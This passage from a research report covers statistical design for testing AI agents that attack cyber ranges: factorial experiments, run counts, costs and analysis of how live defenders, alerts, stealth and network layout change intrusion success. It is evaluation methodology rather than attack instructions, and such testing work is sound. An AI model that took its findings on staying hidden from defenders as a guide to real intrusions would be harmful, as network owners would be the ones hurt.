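If the experimenter adds the users first and then the defender, the defender appears to lower the agent's success rate by only 10 points. In the opposite order, the defender lowers it by 30 points and the users then raise it by 15. Adding features cumulatively gives the correct final rate, but the effect attributed to each feature depends on the order.

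The factorial design includes all four versions, so it gives the effect of each feature in both settings of the other. The average of these two effects is the feature's main effect:

- **Defender:** (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20 points
- **Users:** (−5 + 15) / 2 = +5 points

Users raise the agent's success by 15 points when there is a defender and lower it by 5 points when there isn't, so the interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is 20 points (all own calculations). The main effect of +5 would be misleading on its own because it averages two opposite effects.

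Five features, each either on or off, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An experimenter can halve that number by running only the versions with an even number of features on. This half fraction has 16 versions: the plain network, ten with two features on, and five with four. Each feature is on in eight versions and off in the other eight, so every run helps to estimate all five main effects.

Sixteen versions are just enough to separate the main effects from the pairwise interactions. Let $x_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is on and −1 if it is off, and let $p$ be the success rate:

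$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The equation has one constant, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions, which makes 16 unknowns for 16 versions. It leaves out interactions among three or more features. If these exist, they distort the estimates, because the half fraction mixes each main effect with the interaction of the other four features, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three.

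An interaction among endpoint protection, a live defender and background users is quite plausible. Endpoint protection gives the defender more alerts to act on, but background users may bury those alerts among false ones. In the half fraction, this would look like an interaction between the other two features, layout and type of weakness. An experimenter who finds a large and surprising pairwise interaction should therefore run some or all of the other 16 versions before believing it.

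A more practical problem is the floor effect, where success rates fall too close to zero to show what each feature does. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the plain network and each feature lowers the log-odds by 1.5, it succeeds only about 2% of the time with four features on. If each feature lowers them by 0.7, the rate is still 35% (own calculations). A factorial design therefore works better with mild settings, such as a slower defender, than with the strictest version of every feature.

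The half fraction is probably the best main experiment. Changing one feature at a time is a sensible way to prepare for it, because this shows whether each feature works and how strong to make it. Adding features cumulatively is mainly useful to a company that has already decided the order in which to install its defences.

### Families of equivalent challenges

Building and testing sixteen networks takes a lot of work, and some questions can be answered without them. Honarvar and colleagues wrote a program that turns one Python puzzle into a family of 24 versions with the same solution. It changes names in the code, inserts useless code, scrambles the whole file with an obfuscation tool, or combines these changes. They made families from 16 puzzles and tested 13 model configurations five times on every version.

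| Change to the puzzle | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming | 97.3% |
| One of four kinds of inserted material | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| All four kinds | 64.0% |
| All four kinds and renaming | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% |
| Obfuscation and all four kinds | 24.7% |

They conclude that the four kinds of inserted material have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This is true in percentage points, since the separate drops in success rate add up to 17 points and combining the materials lowers it by 34. In log-odds, however, the combined effect is smaller than the sum, because the separate effects would predict a success rate of about 40%, and the actual rate was 64% (own calculations). The combined version also contained less of each kind, so the comparison isn't quite fair on either scale.

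Inserted material has little effect on success once the file is obfuscated, but this may be a floor effect. Three of the 16 puzzles only require running a supplied script, which models could do no matter how scrambled the code was, so average success could hardly fall below 19% (own calculation).

The same method would work for some features of a range. A program could rename hosts, change addresses and add irrelevant files while leaving the attack path alone, which would test how much an agent relies on memory and how well it copes with clutter. The method can't test hardening, live defence or new types of weakness, because these change what the agent has to do. The token budget also needs to be chosen carefully, since 97.9% of the failures in the puzzle experiment came from reaching the 200,000-token limit. With more tokens, the same changes might have had much less effect.

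### Starting partway

If few agents get past the first host, an experimenter can start them further along the path, with the access they would have gained by then. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of runs reach the midpoint and 50% of those reach the goal. If a defence lowers that 50% to 30%, success over the whole path falls only from 10% to 6%. An experiment that starts at the midpoint would measure the full 20-point drop.

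Multiplying the success rates of the two halves may give the wrong figure for the whole, because an agent placed at the midpoint isn't in the same position as one that got there by itself. The placed agent hasn't filled its context or set off any alerts, but it also hasn't learned anything about the network from the first half.

AISI plans to test Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which will give some evidence on how an agent's starting position affects its success. Mathur reports that the next version will also isolate parts of the network more strongly, so comparing its results with the old ones would mix the effects of the two changes. The clean comparison will be between the two starting positions within the new version.

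### Ending undefended runs at the first alert

An experimenter can estimate the effect of a defender without having one. The range logs alerts but nobody responds, and the experimenter later works out which runs would have reached the goal before a response. If run $i$ sets off its first alert at time $A_i$ and reaches the goal at time $G_i$, the success rate with a response delay of $\delta$ is

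$$S(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,G_i < A_i + \delta\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. Here are five invented runs:

| Run | First alert | Goal reached | Success if the response takes 1 hour | Success if it takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 h | 3 h | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 h | 4 h | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1 h | 9 h | No | No |
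| 4 | Never | 7 h | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.2 h | Never | No | No |

The agent succeeds in 80% of runs without a defender, in 60% if a defender takes three hours to respond, and in 20% if the response takes one hour (own calculations). One set of runs is enough to estimate the success rate for any response delay. Zero Energy's endpoint protection presumably raised alerts that nobody answered, so AISI may already have the data for this calculation.

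This method assumes that the defender takes the first alert seriously and then stops the attack completely. The AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* often didn't, and the run with the fastest detection had the heaviest losses. In a range without users, the first alert also stands out more than it would in a busy company. An agent that expected a response might also have been quieter. The estimate therefore probably overstates the effect of a real defender's response, though it also leaves out any hardening the defender would do. Running one of the versions with an actual defender would show how large the error is.

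### A test of SOLVE+

Some theories of difficulty make predictions that a factorial experiment could test. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring how hard an attack scenario is for a person. The designers divide the scenario into steps and score each step on five skills, including operational security, which largely means staying hidden. If $c_i$ is the score for skill $i$, the difficulty of the step is

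$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{c_i} - 4\right)$$

The exponentials make the hardest skill dominate. The table shows the effect of adding a stealth requirement with a difficulty of 1.9 to a step that needs one other skill. The middle row is Irregular's example, and the other rows are this report's calculations.

| Difficulty of the other skill | Step score with stealth | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
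| 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | Less than 0.1 |

Stealth adds at most about 0.7 points unless it is harder than the other skill (own calculation). Irregular scored an exercise based on the Russian hacking group APT29 this way. Stealth made almost no difference to the two hardest steps, which scored 3.0 and 3.4, but accounted for most of the 0.8 points for an easy file-collection step.

Stealth may matter more on hard tasks than Irregular's formula implies, because an intruder has to stay hidden at every step and one mistake can end the attack. If each of ten steps carries a 10% risk of detection and detection ends the run, a success rate of 50% falls to 17%. Irregular combines step scores with the same kind of formula, so adding stealth at 1.9 to ten steps of difficulty 3.0 raises the whole scenario's score by only about 0.3 points (own calculations).

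To test the SOLVE+ formula, an experimenter could build four versions of a scenario, combining an easy or hard technical task with alerts that either have no consequence or end the run. The agent would have to know in advance whether alerts end the run. SOLVE+ predicts that requiring stealth lowers success much more when the technical task is easy.

To test the size of the effect, the experimenter needs to convert points into success rates, and could do so by first running the agent on tasks that have different scores and don't require stealth. If each additional point lowers the log-odds of success by 1, the rise from 3.0 to 3.2 should lower a 50% success rate to about 44% (own calculation). A drop to 20% would contradict the prediction.

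Such a result could mean the formula is wrong, or that stealth is harder for agents than for people. Irregular says the scores measure difficulty for humans, and its designers assign them by judgement and colleagues review them. Having human testers attempt the same four versions would help distinguish these explanations.

### A check on a real network

Comparing matched versions of a range shows which features affect an agent there, but not whether results on the range predict results elsewhere. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide a rare test outside a range in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had AI agents and ten professionals look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Their scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that creates specialised sub-agents as needed and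 a module that checks their findings. The better of its configurations reported 11 flaws, 9 of them valid, and came second overall.

Results from test environments did not predict performance on the university network well. Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 of the 40 MHBench networks, found nothing there. It stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task structure. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, based on the severity and technical complexity of its findings. Each university score came from a single run, so some of that gap may be luck.

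Researchers could use such discrepancies to find out which realism feature a test network lacks. If Incalmo also stalled in a version of MHBench with many more subnets and harmless hosts, but not in one with new types of weakness, then size and layout probably caused its failure at the university.

The university test has serious limits as a check. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so it provides little evidence about live defence. Lin and colleagues counted flaws instead of measuring how often an agent reached a fixed goal, and they describe their samples as too small for proper statistical tests. They also worked with the IT staff to repair flaws that participants reported, so the network may have changed during the study.

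Researchers can vary what they tell an agent about a working university's network, even though they can't freely change the network's defences to create a matched pair. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS five levels of hints about four flaws that humans had found and it had missed. It found three with the most detailed hints, two at each of the next two levels, none at the fourth, and one when told only which host to examine. With one attempt per flaw at each hint level, this uneven pattern could easily be chance.

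Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas of such environments that other researchers can run. A replica could serve as the plain version in a factorial experiment. Before changing anything, researchers could run the same agents on the replica and the original to see whether the agents get stuck in the same places.

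## Number of runs, analysis and cost

Comparing even perfectly matched networks reveals little if the agent attacks each one only a few times. AISI gave GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts each at The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and Mythos Preview six. If those had been one model's results with and without a defender, they would be weak evidence that the defender halves an intruder's chances.

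### What ten runs can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a difference at least this large if the two true success rates were equal (own calculations).

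If every success rate was equally plausible before the runs, the second true rate has a 90% chance of being higher than the first. But the difference could be anywhere from about −12 to +62 percentage points (own calculations), so the size of the effect is still almost entirely unknown.

Many researchers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 results, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When every run succeeds, the normal interval shrinks to a single point. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs on each of 28 MHBench networks, for which the normal interval would be 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval 57% to 100% (own calculation). Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian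 one.

### Runs per condition

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true success rates in the two conditions and $\bar p$ their average. For 80% power in a test at the 5% level, each condition needs about this many runs:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

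Detecting a fall in success rate from 60% to 30% requires 42 runs per condition, or about 49 with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. With ten runs per condition, the chance of detecting the same fall is at most one in four (own calculations).

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With ten runs per condition, Fisher's test reaches the 5% level only if the observed success rates differ by at least 50 points (own calculation). If the true fall in success rate is 30 points, every significant result overstates it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Card and colleagues on the same problem in language benchmarks.

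Testing five features one at a time takes six versions of the network, a plain one and one for each feature. At 42 runs per version, that is 252 runs. The half fraction, a design with 16 versions in which each feature is on in eight, needs only 96 runs, six per version. Each feature is on in 48 runs and off in the other 48, and all 96 help to estimate every main effect (own calculations).

Neither total is corrected for the number of tests. If no dimension matters, five tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm up to 23% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value. With five tests, that threshold is 1%. This raises the requirement from 42 to 63 runs per condition, or 378 runs in total for one-at-a-time testing (own calculations).

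### When 96 runs are too few

The figure of 96 assumes that the runs are independent and that the feature lowers success from 60% to 30%, averaged over all settings of the other four features. A drop of that size is reasonable if the other four have little effect. If all five have strong effects, each lowers average success by fewer percentage points because of the floor effect.

The table assumes that each feature that matters lowers the log-odds of success by 1.25, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 30%. The last column is rounded up to give a whole number of runs per version. All figures are this report's own calculations.

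| Situation | Average success, feature off | Average success, feature on | Power with 96 runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this feature matters, plain network at 60% | 60% | 30% | 85% | 96 |
| All five matter, plain network at 90% | 44% | 24% | 53% | 192 |
| All five matter, plain network at 60% | 16% | 6% | 34% | 320 |

In the last case, the half fraction needs more runs than one-at-a-time testing. A regression that accounts for the other features would recover some of the lost statistical power, but an easier plain network or milder features would help more. Small drops also take many runs to detect when success rates are near 100%. Detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes more than 400 runs per condition (own calculation).

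A strong interaction can also make a feature's main effect hard to detect. In the earlier invented example, simulated users had a main effect of +5 points because two opposite effects partly cancelled out. Detecting that main effect would take about 3,100 runs in total, and detecting the 20-point interaction would take about 800 (own calculations). An experimenter with 96 runs would probably miss both and might wrongly conclude that simulated users don't matter.

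### Several networks as well as several runs

If all 96 runs used versions of one base network, the results would apply only to that network. Another network might have a second route that makes the same defence useless, and extra runs on the first network would not reveal this.

Runs on the same network also tend to have similar outcomes. Let $m$ be the number of runs per network, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between networks. For estimating average success, the runs are worth their number divided by the design effect:

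$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the value of 96 runs depends heavily on how the experimenter distributes them (own calculations):

| Arrangement | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 networks, 24 runs each | 5.6 | 17 |
| 16 networks, 6 runs each | 2.0 | 48 |
| 96 networks, 1 run each | 1.0 | 96 |

On four networks, even thousands of runs would never be worth more than 20 independent ones.

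The real $\rho$ may be higher. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs on 28 of the 40 MHBench networks, in none on 3, and in some but not all on the other 9. Depending on the exact counts for those 9, $\rho$ is between about 0.5 and 0.8, so Incalmo's 200 runs give about as much information on its average success rate as 50 to 65 independent runs would (own calculations). Base networks built to a common plan would presumably differ less from one another.

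Extra runs on one network still have some value. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) in which collecting more responses per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. More responses stop helping when most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which corresponds here to the choice of networks.

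Miller also proposed an adjustment to the standard error for clustered data like these. Bowyer and colleagues found that this adjustment also gives unreliable intervals when there are few results, so it isn't safe to use in a study with a handful of networks.

A better remedy is to vary each dimension within every base network. Each network is then compared with itself, so its overall difficulty cancels out. Suppose success rates average about 45% and vary between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the effect of a defence varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With eight networks and 96 runs, defending only four of the networks gives a standard error of about 18 points for the estimated effect. Running every network six times with the defence and six times without it reduces the standard error to about 10 points (own calculations).

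In the half fraction, the designers can split the six runs of each version across three base networks, with two runs on each. This requires no additional attack runs, but they have to build and check 48 networks instead of 16.

### A model for all the runs

Most statistical tools for AI evaluation compare two models on the same questions, but comparing one agent's runs on two networks produces unpaired results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats package, calls such designs uncommon in AI evaluation and gives no recommended intervals for them. A regression can handle unpaired results and analyse several dimensions, agents and networks together.

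The logistic model from the half fraction needs extra terms for this. Let $p$ be the chance that agent $a$ succeeds on a version of base network $n$, with the $\beta$ and $x$ terms as before:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_i x_j + \alpha_a + \sum_i \gamma_{ia}x_i + u_n + \sum_i v_{in}x_i$$

The new term $\alpha_a$ is the agent's general strength relative to a reference agent, and $\gamma_{ia}$ is how much more or less feature $i$ affects that agent. The term $u_n$ is how easy the network is, and $v_{in}$ is how much the feature's effect differs on that network. With a single agent, the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ terms drop out.

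Ninety-six runs are too few to estimate that many numbers separately. A hierarchical model treats the network terms as draws from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for poorly measured networks towards the average. A Bayesian version also needs priors, which are initial assumptions about plausible effect sizes. These matter most when a feature stops every attack, as the defenders on MHBench did. An ordinary logistic regression would then push that feature's coefficient towards minus infinity, while a sensible prior keeps it finite. AISI has published HiBayES, a framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of evaluations. With only three base networks, however, the priors will largely determine the model's estimate of how much effects vary between networks.

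*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a simpler model that treats the success rate in each configuration, such as each prompt template, as a draw from a shared distribution. Applied to the versions of a range, it would estimate from few runs how widely success varies between them, but it wouldn't show which dimension causes the variation.

Coefficients in log-odds are hard to interpret, so the analyst should convert them into changes in success probability. For every network and agent in the experiment, the analyst uses the model to predict the probability of success with the feature off and then on, leaving everything else as it is, and averages the differences. This average estimates the sensitivity $S$, and repeating the calculation across the plausible values of the coefficients gives an interval for $S$. Turning a feature on changes the log-odds by $2\beta_i$ plus any interaction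 terms. If the total change is −1.25, the success probability falls from 90% to 72% on one network, from 60% to 30% on a second, and from 10% to 3% on a third, an average change of −18 percentage points (own calculations).

### Runs that stop before the agent succeeds

The time an agent needs to succeed can show an effect that the success rate does not, but some runs end before the agent succeeds. Their times are censored, meaning the experimenter knows only a minimum for the time to success. That minimum is ten hours for a run that reaches a ten-hour limit, and shorter for a run that an unrelated fault interrupts, such as the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

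Suppose an agent makes five runs. One succeeds after 3 hours and another after 6, a fault ends a third after 4 hours, and two reach the ten-hour limit without success. Counting the broken run as a failure gives a success rate of 40%, and dropping it gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method counts the broken run until the fault. One of the five runs in progress at 3 hours succeeds then, as does one of the three still in progress at 6 hours. The estimated chance of not succeeding within ten hours is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and the success rate is 47% (own calculations).

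A run that ends because the agent gives up, or because a defender expels it for good, counts as a failure, not a censored run, because more time wouldn't have helped. Treating these runs as censored could make a defender who expelled most intruders early appear to have no effect, because the estimate would depend mainly on the few who remained.

A Cox model extends this approach to several features at once, estimating how much each one raises or lowers the rate of success at any moment among the runs still in progress. This would be useful when agents succeed in nearly every run, because a defence might double the time an agent needs without preventing any successes.

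### Average effects and shares of variance

Researchers can use the model's estimates to rank the dimensions in at least two ways. One way is by average effect, which is how many percentage points each dimension adds to or removes from the success rate. Another is by a variance-based measure, which is how much of the variation in success across all versions each dimension explains.

The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that a dimension explains by itself, and the total Sobol index adds every interaction involving it. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the dimensions that take part, so the shares add up to 100%. For the earlier example with a defender and simulated users, the measures are as follows (own calculations):

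| Measure | Live defender | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −20 points | +5 points |
| First-order Sobol index | 76% | 5% |
| Total Sobol index | 95% | 24% |
| Shapley share | 86% | 14% |

The gap between the two Sobol indices for users shows that users matter mainly in combination with the defender, which can't be seen from their average effect. But none of the variance measures shows whether a dimension helps or hinders the attacker.

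The share of variance a feature explains also depends on what proportion of the networks have it. Suppose a defender lowers success by 20 points and a segmented layout lowers it by 15, with no interaction. If half of the networks have each feature, the defender explains 64% of the variance. If 90% have a defender and half still have a segmented layout, the defender explains 39% and layout explains the rest, even though each feature's effect on a run is the same (own calculations).

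The choice of settings affects both kinds of ranking. For example, Nyberg and colleagues found that only alert errors mattered, but they compared error rates of 0% and 1%. On the emulated network behind their simulation, they estimated a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per attack step without users and 3.3% with them. Comparing those two rates might have shown a much smaller effect, because the defender with fixed rules had already lost most of its benefit at 1%.

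Ranking features mainly by average effect is better than ranking them by variance share, because a reader can see which change produced each effect (for example, "adding this defender lowered success by 20 points"). Variance shares are also useful for finding interactions, provided the experimenter reports the settings and how often each one occurred.

### What 96 runs would cost

Singer and colleagues give an upper limit of $15 and 75 minutes for an MHBench run. Zero Energy is far more expensive. Help Net Security reports medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The totals below are this report's own calculations.

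| Basis | Cost of 96 runs | Time if run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo on MHBench, ceiling | $1,440 | 120 hours (5 days) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, median | about $16,100 | 1,478 hours (62 days) |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, median | about $41,200 | 4,090 hours (170 days) |

Running ten copies of the range in parallel would cut the longest of these times to about 17 days. The alternative, 252 one-at-a-time runs, would cost $3,780 at Incalmo's maximum per run and about $42,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median per run (own calculations).

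The Zero Energy totals are rough because a total depends on the mean cost, and a few very long runs can raise the mean well above the median. Costs do vary, since Engadget puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at about $50. Mathur also describes the medians as costs per successful run, but in a useful experiment many runs would fail, and a failed run can continue until it reaches the limit. An AI defender would add its own costs to every run it takes part in.

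Labour probably costs more than running either the attacker or the defender. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the half fraction needs 16 working versions, although these can share most of their design. Testing every combination of agent and network is impractical even on cheap ranges. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing every combination of nine attack systems, ten models and 40 networks five times could cost $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran only some of the combinations.

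### Cheap runs first

The sensible approach is to screen all five dimensions with cheap runs and spend the rest of the budget on the few that seem to affect intrusion success most.

The experimenter first does a pilot of about 20 runs, ten on the plain network and ten on a version with four features turned on. If the agent succeeds in every run or fails in every run, the experimenter can change the agent, the time limit or the strength of the features before building the other versions. Ten failures on the four-feature version are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 28% (own calculation), so they are a reason to make the features milder but don't prove that success is impossible.

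The screening stage uses the half fraction, with 96 runs in random order across two or three base networks. Its estimates have a standard error of about 10 points. Even if no dimension mattered, the largest of the five estimated effects would exceed 15 points about half the time (own calculations). The dimension with the largest estimated effect therefore needs to be tested again with new runs, because its first estimate is probably too large.

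In the confirmation stage, the experimenter keeps the two or three dimensions with the largest effects and tests all their combinations, preferably on base networks not used in the screening. Three dimensions produce eight versions, and 15 runs of each (120 in total) give 80% power to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30%, even with Holm's correction for three tests, if interactions are weak and most of the variation comes from individual runs. All three stages together take 236 runs, which would cost at most $3,540 at Incalmo's ceiling of $15 per run (own calculations).

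Stopping early could save some of these runs, but fewer than published results suggest. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, introduced optstop, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. It removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten repetitions. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a leaner design may save less, though each avoided trial is worth more when trials are long. Arviv (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, reports an 80% reduction in one example that allowed a confidence interval 2.5 points wide. An interval that narrow would take about 6,100 runs on a range with a 50% success rate (own calculation), so a 96-run experiment has little precision to spare.

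The experimenter has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Checking an ordinary significance test after each fifth of the runs and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Stopping after a series of failures is also risky when success is rare but important, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

A weak agent seldom gets far enough for a live defender or a segmented layout to stop it, so screening with a cheap agent could rank those dimensions too low, even with more runs. If a stronger agent with an intermediate success rate is available, the experimenter should use it for the confirmation stage and include any dimension that the cheap agent rarely reached. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 120 runs would come to about $20,200 (own calculation). The effects of dimensions not selected for confirmation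 remain unresolved, because with a standard error of 10 points, an estimated effect of −10 is compatible with anything from −30 to +10.
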